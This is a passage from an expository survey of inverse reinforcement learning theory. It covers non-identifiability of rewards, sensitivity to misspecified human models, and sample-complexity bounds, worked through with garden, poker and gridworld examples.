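A machine that must act for her in this state of ignorance risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If every reward function with values between −1 and 1 is possible, then whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. This is because for every possible R, −R is also possible. A policy's regrets under R and −R always add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so they can't both be less than half of it. For example, a machine choosing once between two doors could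 pick one worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a regret of 2. Flipping a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1, and no method reduces it further.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, and contrived explanations are usually ruled out by Occam's razor, the preference for simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They construct three absurd pairs that fit any policy. The table shows these pairs for the garden, along with a sensible reading and its opposite.

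| Reading of the walk | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Chooses the best route | Likes the gate, dislikes mud |
| Indifferent | Walks this way whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Greedy | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other |
| Greedy, negated | Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other |
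| Sensible, negated | Chooses the worst route | Dislikes the gate, likes mud |

The absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. For every pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do so is short, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent pair and the two greedy pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because a program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to build any of them.

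Suppose the sensible pair needs a program 50 bits longer than the indifferent one. A prior that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit would make the sensible pair about 10¹⁵ times less probable at the outset. No observation could correct this, since both pairs predict all of the woman's behaviour.

The last row of the table is a separate problem. Adding one minus sign to the planner and another to the reward function turns the sensible pair into its opposite, so the two pairs are about equally simple. If they were exactly equally probable, their average reward would be zero everywhere. A machine that planned for the average, following Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, would then have no reason to choose one action over another.

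### What the argument rests on

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are simple, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex. Their evidence is that judgements about rationality are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, although the digits were irrelevant, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to specify the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in another changed their minds about the rational choice after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore contains information about the person judging rationality, which the behaviour does not supply.

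This is plausible, though informal. The problem of the negated pair doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its negation would be nearly as simple.

The argument also depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program varies between languages. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a reasonable language express a few basic operations briefly, such as negating a reward function or picking the largest of several numbers. They leave it to intuition how brief these expressions must be. This is a gap in the formal argument, but it offers little practical help in finding the sensible pair, since anyone designing a language to favour that pair would already have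 to know it.

Other definitions of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones would not help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

A more promising approach is to use evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. Both reward functions explain the call, even though they are exact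 opposites.

Someone who could inspect Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell which version of her is the real one, because one estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. But the inspector would have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob. The variable names in a computer program give a hint, which may be misleading, but a brain has no such labels.

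### Normative assumptions

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share beliefs that they did not get from observation alone. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*, which are about which goals are likely and what counts as nearly rational behaviour. For instance, watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards can show what she wants only if one assumes that, knowing them, she would act on what she wants.

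These assumptions also affect what counts as manipulation. If an advertisement leads someone to buy a product, then under one pair she wanted it, and under another the advertisement pushed her into a mistake. Both pairs predict the purchase, so a system that learned only from purchases could conclude that she likes whatever its advertisements made her buy.

Inference becomes possible again once the observer makes an assumption about the planner, and that assumption need not be very precise. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who uses the Boltzmann model for a person who is not Boltzmann-rational but who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. With unlimited data, the observer infers a reward function with exactly the same optimal policies in that environment as her true one. Suppose the woman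 in the garden goes left on six walks in ten, and would do so however much she disliked mud, as long as left was better. The observer misjudges how much she minds mud but still learns that she should go left.

The condition is also necessary, because the guarantee fails if a person's most common action is sometimes not her best one. Occasional slips, however irregular, are therefore harmless in the long run, but habitual mistakes are not, since someone who puts off unpleasant work every evening appears to prefer putting it off.

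An observer needs a more accurate model of the demonstrator to rank all policies correctly than to find the best one. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who uses the Boltzmann model can then be wrong only about the rationality coefficient β. This error is harmless because the model depends only on the product of β and the reward. If the true β is 1 and the observer assumes 0.5, the inferred rewards are all twice as large as the true ones, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

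This works only if the observer can rescale the whole reward function. In the garden, the observer already knows what the gate and each step are worth. If the woman goes left 88 percent of the time and the observer assumes that β is 0.5, the observer infers a mud penalty of 6 instead of 4. In a garden where avoiding the mud takes five extra steps, a system that relied on this estimate would take the detour, with a regret of 1.

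The model of a perfect demonstrator is far more fragile. Skalse and Abate prove that it tolerates no misspecification at all.

### Small errors that can do great damage

A wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about where actions lead invalidates the guarantee for all the standard models. Because that result is all-or-nothing, Skalse and Abate (2024) then studied how large the errors could be in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are almost unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward function causes little regret under the other, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

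Under the Boltzmann model, the error in the inferred reward function provably stays within a chosen limit if and only if the person acts exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person would with a reward function that differs from their own by no more than that limit. Many small mistakes do not meet this condition. For example, if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no limit below 0.5 holds for every reward function.

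For example, a traveller can go straight to her destination or stop at an inn on the way, and her behaviour shows that stopping is worth 1 more to her than going straight. Her discount factor is 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. One reward function that fits under that assumption gives 1 for reaching the inn and nothing for the rest of the journey. Another gives −909 for reaching the inn and 1,000 for the rest of the journey, which comes to −909 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 1. With her real discount factor, the second comes to −909 + 0.90 × 1,000 = −9, so it implies that she should go straight. A smaller error in the discount factor would need larger rewards to have this effect, but the theorem sets no limit on their size.

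A machine that also planned with a discount factor of 0.91 would still stop at the inn, because its two errors would cancel. Problems arise when someone corrects the discount factor or uses the reward elsewhere. An error of 0.01 is modest, given how widely published estimates of how people discount the future vary.

Errors about where actions lead have a similar effect. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a woman walks on an icy field. When she steps right, she moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Steps in other directions slip in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move that takes her rightward. Another gives 2 for each rightward diagonal and −1 for moving straight right, so a step to the right still averages 1. If both treat leftward moves as the mirror image, with the signs reversed, her behaviour on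 the ice cannot distinguish them. On dry ground, where steps go straight, she would go right under the first function and left under the second. An observer who sees her step right and wrongly thinks the field is dry will conclude that she likes moving straight right, when she may dislike it.

Even with a correct model, a small error in the estimated policy can lead to a large error by this measure. If going left is worth 0.01 more to a person than going right, she goes left 50.25 percent of the time when β = 1, and someone with the opposite preference goes left 49.75 percent of the time. Confusing the two counts as the largest possible error, a distance of 1, although acting on the wrong preference would lose only 0.01 of reward per choice. Skalse and Abate point out that excluding very small rewards does not solve the problem. Large rewards can nearly cancel, as in the two-state example,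 where one person was indifferent although her rewards ranged from −1.593 to 0.307.

All these results concern the worst case, so one pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if nobody would have either of them. For example, few travellers would value an inn at −909 and the road beyond it at 1,000. Restricting the candidate reward functions can restore the guarantee, provided the true one is still among them. For instance, if only a single step in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so assuming the wrong discount factor is harmless.

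### When better models give better rewards

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic, although they too begin with a negative result. They study an observer who describes the reward with a few numbers (parameters) and chooses the values that make the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in the observer's model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

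Their worst-case theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. It shows that for any assumed model of the demonstrator and any finite set of demonstrations, the squared error in the inferred parameters can be more than half the largest possible. This can happen even when the demonstrator's behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, and the observed actions are the ones the demonstrator was most likely to take.

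In their illustration, the actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ between 0 and 1 determines whether low or high numbers are better. The observer sees the demonstrator take one action, the number 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But her θ is close to 0, and people like her greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that her action probabilities differ very little overall from the model's.

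Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because her quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions in the data. They therefore look for conditions that exclude her. The main one, *strong log-concavity*, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the parameters change, by at least a fixed amount c. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Under this condition and the assumption that the data single out the true parameters,

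E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

Here θ* denotes the true parameters, θ̃ the inferred ones, E the average over possible sets of demonstrations, and D the average divergence between the person and the model in the situations she visits.

With unlimited data, θ̃ fits the behaviour better than θ* does under the wrong model. The improvement can't exceed D, because no model predicts the person better on average than her own probabilities do. By the curvature condition, the improvement is also at least c/2 times the squared distance between θ̃ and θ*. That squared distance is therefore at most 2D/c, so halving the bound on the distance requires reducing D to a quarter of its value.

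The condition can fail in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues prove that D is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, but the constant of proportionality can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their formula allows D to be as large as 500. In their grid experiments, the single parameter could be wrong by at most 3 even without the theorem. The theorem supports the expectation that better models help, but it doesn't establish how good a model has to be.

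Hong and colleagues' result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors because the two make different assumptions. Skalse and Abate's counterexamples use potential shaping, which changes the reward function without changing how well it fits the data, so strong log-concavity fails. Hong and colleagues exclude such changes by assumption, and their experiments exclude them by leaving only one number unknown. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases the data don't single out one reward function. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

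Hong and colleagues first tested their expectation on three grids with a goal, lava and a less valuable stopping place. The observer had to infer the value of the goal from the behaviour of simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future. Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was from simulated players who misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning the game. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

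For the last test, the researchers collected games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the observer's model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the observer's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. This is encouraging, but they already had the imitation and moved the model straight towards it. Researchers who improve a model of people without knowing the right answer may correct one bias and leave another that had been offsetting it.

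### Options the person did not consider

An observer who understands how a person chooses can still be wrong about which options she was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

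Suppose the woman in the garden doesn't know about the path to the left of the pond. She dislikes mud but takes the muddy path on the right every time, because she thinks it is the only one. The observer assumes she is choosing between the two paths, and starts with even odds between her real goal and goal D, under which she doesn't mind mud. Each walk then makes the observer more confident in the wrong goal. With β = 1, one walk raises the probability of D to 88 percent, and three raise it to 99.7 percent.

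Freedman and colleagues simulated different kinds of mismatch between the options a person considered and the options a robot thought she considered. They generated both sets of options at random in four grids with lava and a goal. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have done had it known the person's real options. For each kind of mismatch, the error caused no regret in at least half the cases. Regret was highest when the robot wrongly thought the person had considered the best option and also missed options she had considered. It could then be ten times as high as the worst regret from either mistake alone. In the extreme case, the robot thinks the person chose the worst option over all the others, and infers something close to the opposite of her goal.

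Some errors cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when a person would choose the same option from either of two sets and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the reverse. Exchanging the two sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. This result doesn't cover a bias that always runs in the same direction. In another of their grids, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal". The best route avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected that route, so it drew badly wrong conclusions about what she wanted.

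A robot can detect the error only if the person does something that isn't on its list of possible choices. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on some safe standard behaviour. The robot can't detect the error in the shopper's case, because buying the expensive peanuts is on the list.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Someone who is still learning a task doesn't follow a fixed policy, although inference methods usually assume she does. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that learning can make her behaviour more informative about her preferences.

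In their simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are switched. If switches happen half the time, the buttons have the same effect. A person who knows this presses them at random, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. A person who is still learning what the buttons do tends to press the first button again if it gave her an apple and she liked it. If a liked fruit is worth 1 to her, a disliked one −1, and the other button 0 until she tries it, then with β = 1 she presses the first button again 73 percent of the time after a fruit she likes and 27 percent after one she doesn't. Her next choice therefore gives an observer who saw the apple evidence about whether she likes apples.

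Giles and Chan also constructed an environment with four reward functions that potential shaping makes indistinguishable to an observer watching a steady Boltzmann-rational person. The observer learned nothing from 500 demonstrations by such a person, but was almost certain of the right reward function after 500 by a simulated learner with β = 5. The additional evidence came from how the learner responded to rewards before settling on a policy.

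A demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more than a steady one, but this advantage depends on the observer knowing that she is learning. Giles and Chan tested a five-by-five grid with 25 candidate reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4 percent of the time. Learners were more informative than steady demonstrators when choices were rather random (β = 2), but less informative at β = 10. When an observer mistook a learner with β = 2 for a steady demonstrator, the probability of the right reward function was barely above 4 percent after 181 demonstrations. The early demonstrations misled the observer most, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them. In most cases, an observer who knew that the person was learning did well even with wrong details about how she learned.

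Giles and Chan's results come from simulations with particular learning rules. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer under two broader assumptions. The first is that the demonstrator is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that her average regret per step shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then predict her best action by assuming it is the last one she took. When there is only one situation and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret exceeds hers by at most 1.

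No method guarantees that the observer will learn anything more, however long the demonstrations continue. A no-regret learner may happen to pick the best action at the start and never try another. Her behaviour then fits both a reward function that gives 1 to that action and 0 to the rest and one that values all actions equally. This doesn't contradict Giles and Chan, whose learners made informative mistakes in a way that the observer could model. The no-regret assumption doesn't specify what mistakes, if any, a learner makes on the way to doing well.

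The second assumption is that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the actions' values that become accurate over time. The observer counts how often she chooses each action, then takes the logarithms of these frequencies and divides by β to estimate the rewards up to an added constant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with more data. If her estimates improve at a typical rate, the bound on the observer's average error after 10,000 steps is roughly a tenth of the bound after 100.

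The guarantee is weak for actions she rarely takes, because the bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action. If β = 1 and an action is worth 5 less than the best one, she takes it less than 0.7 percent of the time, which makes the bound about 150 times larger than if that probability were close to 1. Because she avoids the worst actions, the observer learns slowly how bad they are.

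## Proofs about how many demonstrations are needed

Someone who watches real people sees a limited number of walks, so theorists prove *sample bounds*. In the standard form, the error after N demonstrations is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the model is right. The probability is over which walks the observer happens to see, since they may be untypical. The bound uses no prior, and anyone can calculate the required N before the first walk.

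Suppose the observer only wants to know the share of walks on which the woman in the garden goes right, through the mud. The share observed in N walks differs from the true share by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nt²), by *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result about averages. For 95 percent confidence, 185 walks are enough to get within 10 percentage points. Getting within 1 point takes 18,445 walks under the same bound, because ten times the precision requires a hundred times the data.

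### Matching what the demonstrator does

The best-known bound extends this calculation from one share to several. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as whether a square is muddy. The observer doesn't know the weights. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its *feature expectations*, the average total of each feature along a path, with later steps discounted.

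A system that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore achieves the same value as she does, whatever the weights are. If the woman goes right on 12 percent of her walks, she averages 0.12 muddy steps and 4.76 steps in all. A system that reaches the gate with the same averages does as well as she does whether she minds mud or sun, because both are on the same square and the system lands there as often as she does. Abbeel and Ng point out that their method need not recover the true reward.

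Their algorithm starts from a random policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the set. It repeats these steps until the margin is at most ε. The system can then pick one of the policies at random before each run, with probabilities chosen so that the averages come close to the demonstrator's.

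The number of demonstrations matters because the observer has to estimate the demonstrator's averages. If each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, a feature's total over a path is at most 1/(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate for one feature is off by more than t with probability at most

2·exp(−2N t² (1 − γ)²).

The probability that any of the k estimates is off by more than t is at most k times as large. Let the estimates account for half of the permitted error ε and the algorithm's imperfect matching for the other half. If every estimate is off by at most ε/(2√k), the k errors combine to a distance of at most ε/2. Substituting this for t and setting the total probability of failure to δ gives Abbeel and Ng's bound:

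N ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a similar bound for a different algorithm:

N ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ), where ε′ is at most ε/3.

Syed and Schapire's bound doesn't have the factor k because they limit the largest error in any single feature instead of the combined distance. That is enough when the sizes of the weights add up to 1, since a weighted average of errors can't exceed the largest error. Their bound is lower than Abbeel and Ng's when there are more than nine features. They believe the same argument would work for Abbeel and Ng's method, so the difference is probably in the proofs and not in how much data the algorithms need.

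### Millions of demonstrations for a small grid

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) calculated how many demonstrations these bounds require for a set of gridworlds at 95 percent confidence.

| Regret limit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 1,624,056 | 406,014 | 180,451 | 101,504 | 64,963 |
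| Syed and Schapire | 3,654,126 | 913,532 | 406,014 | 228,383 | 146,166 |

The entries match the two formulas with four features and a discount factor of 0.95. In both rows, the number of demonstrations scales as 1/ε², so a limit five times as loose needs one twenty-fifth as many. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra demonstrations than tightening the limit, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. Reducing the probability of failure from 5 percent to 0.1 percent takes 77 percent more demonstrations.

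Trinh and colleagues call the older bounds highly impractical, and collecting 1.6 million demonstrations to teach a robot to cross a grid would be unrealistic. Their own Bayesian stopping test needs orders of magnitude fewer. But the table makes the older bounds look somewhat worse than they are. In the formulas, ε is an amount of reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, a policy's value can be as high as 20, so a limit of 0.1 is very strict. Trinh and colleagues express their own regret limits as a share of the gap between the best policy and a random one. If that gap were 10, a limit of 0.1 on their scale would correspond to ε = 1, and Abbeel and Ng's formula would give 16,241 demonstrations.

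That is still a lot, mainly because the bound has to hold for every demonstrator and environment that fits the assumptions. If the woman always starts from the same square, takes the same route and never slips, one walk reveals her feature expectations exactly, but the formula gives the same N as for someone whose walks vary wildly. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative even when behaviour does vary. If she goes right on 12 percent of her walks, about 40 walks are usually enough to estimate that share within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, compared with the 185 that the inequality gives.

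The method also matches every feature, including those that don't affect the choice at hand. In the garden, two walks were enough for a Bayesian observer who had a prior with three candidate goals and knew β. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires more demonstrations partly because it covers all possible weights and doesn't need a model of the demonstrator's mistakes.

### How few samples could be enough

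An upper bound like Abbeel and Ng's shows that N demonstrations are sufficient, but fewer might be enough. A *lower bound* shows that with fewer than some number of samples, every possible method fails on at least one problem.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed when rewards are *separable*. Rewards are separable if, once they are scaled so that their sizes add up to 1, the demonstrator's action in every state is better than each alternative by at least a margin β. They construct a collection of problems that need different reward functions but produce very similar data. They apply Fano's inequality, which limits how often any method can identify the right problem when the data carry little information about it.

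In Komanduru and Honorio's hardest case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of states. By their formula, with 1,000 states, an observer who has at most 807 samples fails to identify the right problem at least half the time. With 10,000 states, the same is true up to 11,456 samples. In a second version of the result, the bound is proportional to 1/β², so a smaller margin β also increases the number of samples needed. Komanduru and Honorio tested five existing methods, including Ng and Russell's and Ramachandran and Amir's, on a problem with seven states and seven actions. When the number of samples was near the lower bound, each method found a reward that led to the right policy in fewer than half the trials.

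The observer in this proof already knows the demonstrator's policy and uses the samples to learn where actions lead, so the samples are not demonstrations in the usual sense. The problems differ only in the effects of an action that a perfect demonstrator never takes, so watching her would not reveal those effects. Someone who already knows the environment, like the observer of the garden, would need none of these samples.

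The same distinction matters for Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They set a more demanding goal, which is to learn the whole feasible set for a perfect demonstrator. An estimated set is within ε of the true one if every reward function in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most ε for every state, action and step. Metelli and colleagues first assume that the observer knows the policy and can test any action in any state. With S states, A actions and a deadline after H steps, the hardest environments then require at least

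(1/512) · (H²SA/ε²) · (½·ln(1/δ) + S/5)

samples on average. This applies when actions have the same effects at every step. If the effects can change from step to step, H² becomes H³ and the constant 1/512 becomes 1/1,024.

They also prove that a simple method, which tests every action in every state equally often, needs no more samples than the lower bound, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Those factors can be large. For nine squares, four actions, 12 steps, an error of 0.1 and 99 percent confidence, the lower bound is about 4,150 samples, and the number they prove sufficient is about 480 million. Both formulas show the same growth with the size of the problem and the precision, but their results are too far apart for an engineer to use them to decide how much data to collect.

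### Actions that the demonstrator almost never takes

Metelli and colleagues then reverse the assumptions, so that the observer knows the environment but not the policy. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in a given state, seeing her act once in each state is enough. The problem is harder when she sometimes varies her behaviour because several actions are equally good.

If a perfect demonstrator takes an action even once, it must be as good as any other, however often she takes it. An action she never takes may be much worse. The observer therefore has to find out whether she ever takes each action, which can take a very long time. If she takes an action with probability p whenever she is in a state, the probability of not seeing it in N visits is (1 − p)ᴺ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the observer needs 299 visits when p is 1 percent and 29,956 when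 p is 0.01 percent. If p can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of visits is always enough.

The lower bound that Metelli and colleagues prove has the same form. It is proportional to

S · ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p_min)),

where p_min is the smallest probability with which the demonstrator takes any action that she takes at all. As p_min approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity. Missing a rare action also causes a large error in the feasible set. In their proof, the rare action must have the same reward as the usual one if she takes it, but it could have a reward of −1 against the usual action's 1 if she doesn't.

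This need for infinitely many demonstrations applies to learning the feasible set, but acting well in the same environment is much easier. If two actions are equally good and the observer only sees one of them, a system that always takes that one has no regret. The unseen action matters when the learned reward has to transfer to a new setting, such as one where the usual action is unavailable. The result also assumes a perfect demonstrator. If the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, seeing a rare action once doesn't prove that it is as good as the others.

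Assuming that rewards depend only on the state makes them easier to identify when the environment is known. But Metelli and colleagues show that when the environment must be estimated from finite data, a tiny error in the estimate can completely change the feasible set under this assumption. Suppose one action leads to square X with probability 50.5 percent and otherwise to square Y, while the other action makes both equally likely. If the actions differ in no other way, a perfect demonstrator who always takes the first must like X at least as much as Y. An observer who estimates the 50.5 percent as 49.5 percent would conclude that she likes Y at least as much as X. If rewards could also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for taking the first action would explain her choice as well, and the set would still contain reward functions close to the true one.

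### Poor demonstrators and large problems

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee compares the system with the demonstrator, not with the best possible policy. If the woman takes the muddy route by mistake on 12 percent of her walks, a system that matches her averages has a regret of 0.24 per walk, and more demonstrations won't reduce it.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm can do better than the demonstrator. They describe the problem as a game in which the system picks a policy and an opponent picks the feature weights that make this policy look worst compared with the demonstrator's. The algorithm repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator's. The system then follows a policy picked at random from all the rounds.

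To gain anything from this, the observer must know whether each feature is good or bad. Suppose a distracted woman averages seven steps per walk and half a muddy step, and the observer knows that she dislikes both steps and mud. The left route takes five steps and has no mud, so it saves her two steps and half a muddy step. The gain is therefore at least 0.5 whatever the weights, as long as they add up to 1. Abbeel and Ng's method would instead try to reproduce her averages. Syed and Schapire's algorithm works even without demonstrations, when it looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value. But if the observer is wrong and she enjoys mud, the left route could make things worse for her.

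Both upper bounds depend on the number of features but not the number of states, so they suit large environments. One of Abbeel and Ng's test grids had 16,384 squares, but 64 features were enough to describe the reward because it was constant within each block of 16 by 16 squares. The features must be able to represent the reward accurately, though. In Syed and Schapire's bound, if the best weighted sum of features differs from the true reward by up to 0.01 in some state, the permitted error has to include an extra 0.4 when γ = 0.95. Their theorem then gives no guarantee for any permitted error below 0.4, however many demonstrations the observer collects.

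*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* adapts this approach to answering questions, where there may be far too many questions and answers to list. Each demonstration is one correct answer to a question that may have many. The paper assumes that the rule for which answers are correct comes from a limited class. This is weaker than assuming that the demonstrator's policy does, because the demonstrator can choose among correct answers in any way. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles that part of the requirement. The resulting system answers nearly as well as the demonstrator, whereas choosing the model that makes the observed answers most probable can fail in this setting.

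### Counting surprises

All these bounds assume that a system first collects demonstrations and then acts. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a system that acts from the start, across a series of tasks, and count how often it needs correcting.

The system knows each task's environment and task reward, but not the person's own reward function, which stays the same across tasks. She wants to maximise the sum of the two rewards. In Amin and colleagues' example, a self-driving car's task reward is for parking and the person's own reward is for courtesy to other road users, so she would be disappointed if the car parked neatly but boxed in its neighbours.

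For each task, the system proposes a policy. If the policy's regret is at most ε, the person says nothing. If it is higher, she is surprised and demonstrates the best policy, and the system updates its beliefs about her reward. How many times the system can surprise her depends on who chooses the tasks.

If the system chooses the tasks, it needs very few demonstrations. It can use a halving search like Amin and Singh's, adjusting the task reward on each square rather than the odds of a gamble. The search finds the point at which the person switches between staying on that square and moving to a reference square, whose reward is fixed at zero. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find all of them to within 0.01, whether there are nine squares or a million. There are also guarantees for less powerful forms of choice, such as picking where the next demonstration starts.

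If circumstances determine the tasks, which may be the worst possible ones, the number of surprises depends on d, the number of unknown reward values. Amin and colleagues' algorithm tracks a region containing every reward function that is still possible and acts as if the one at its centre were correct. When the person is surprised, her policy must be better than the system's under her true reward but no better under the central one. The system can therefore discard the half of the region on the wrong side of the centre. It then encloses the rest in the smallest possible ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and continues from the new centre.

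Each surprise shrinks the volume of the ellipsoid by at least a fixed percentage, which is about 5 percent when d = 8. The region always keeps a small neighbourhood of the true reward, so it can't shrink forever. This limits the number of surprises to

2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε).

With nine squares, one of which serves as the reference, d is 8, so the limit is about 680 surprises for ε = 0.1 and about 1,010 for ε = 0.01. Making ε ten times smaller raises this limit by about half, whereas it multiplies the number of demonstrations in Abbeel and Ng's bound by 100.

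Some dependence on d is unavoidable when the system can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues prove that the worst sequence of tasks causes at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) surprises. In their proof, an adversary asks about one reward value at a time and sets each question so that the system has an even chance of being wrong. The system therefore has to learn the values separately, though it could have learned them all at once by designing the tasks itself. The algorithm's limit is still larger than this lower bound by roughly a factor of d.

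The slow growth with precision depends on each demonstration revealing how often the person's best policy visits every square. Amin and colleagues also consider a person who watches a single run and, when the system makes a bad move, shows one path onwards from that point. She starts there because if she started afresh, she might never reach the situation that the system got wrong. A single path is a noisy sample of her policy, so the system has to combine a batch of corrections before each update. The limit on surprises is then proportional to 1/ε² again, apart from logarithmic factors.

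Counting surprises makes sense for a system that will keep working with the same person, but she has to check every task and recognise every serious mistake. The bound also doesn't limit how bad each mistake is or how late the last one can come, so a long run without surprises is weak evidence that the system has learned her reward. If every task is the same, the system can copy her first demonstration forever and never surprise her again, despite having learned little about what she wants.

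Amin and colleagues prove that the system has identified a person's reward to within ε once its behaviour would not surprise her on any possible task, but the system can't reach that point just by waiting. Even in a fixed environment, it can identify her reward by choosing the task rewards, provided the available policies differ enough in the features they collect.

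## Simulations of systems that decide when they have seen enough

A system can check after each demonstration whether it has seen enough, instead of relying on a bound calculated in advance. Trinh and colleagues designed such a check for robots, based on Bayesian IRL, and tested it in simulation.

### When to stop watching

After each demonstration, the system updates its posterior, picks the most probable reward function and works out the best policy for it. It stops asking for demonstrations as soon as

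P(regret ≤ ε | data) ≥ α.

Demonstration sufficiency requires the system's regret to be at most ε with probability at least α, usually 0.95. Regret is calculated for the policy the system would follow if it stopped now.

Someone has to choose ε, which is hard to do in units of reward because their scale is arbitrary. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide the regret by the gap between the best policy and a policy that moves at random:

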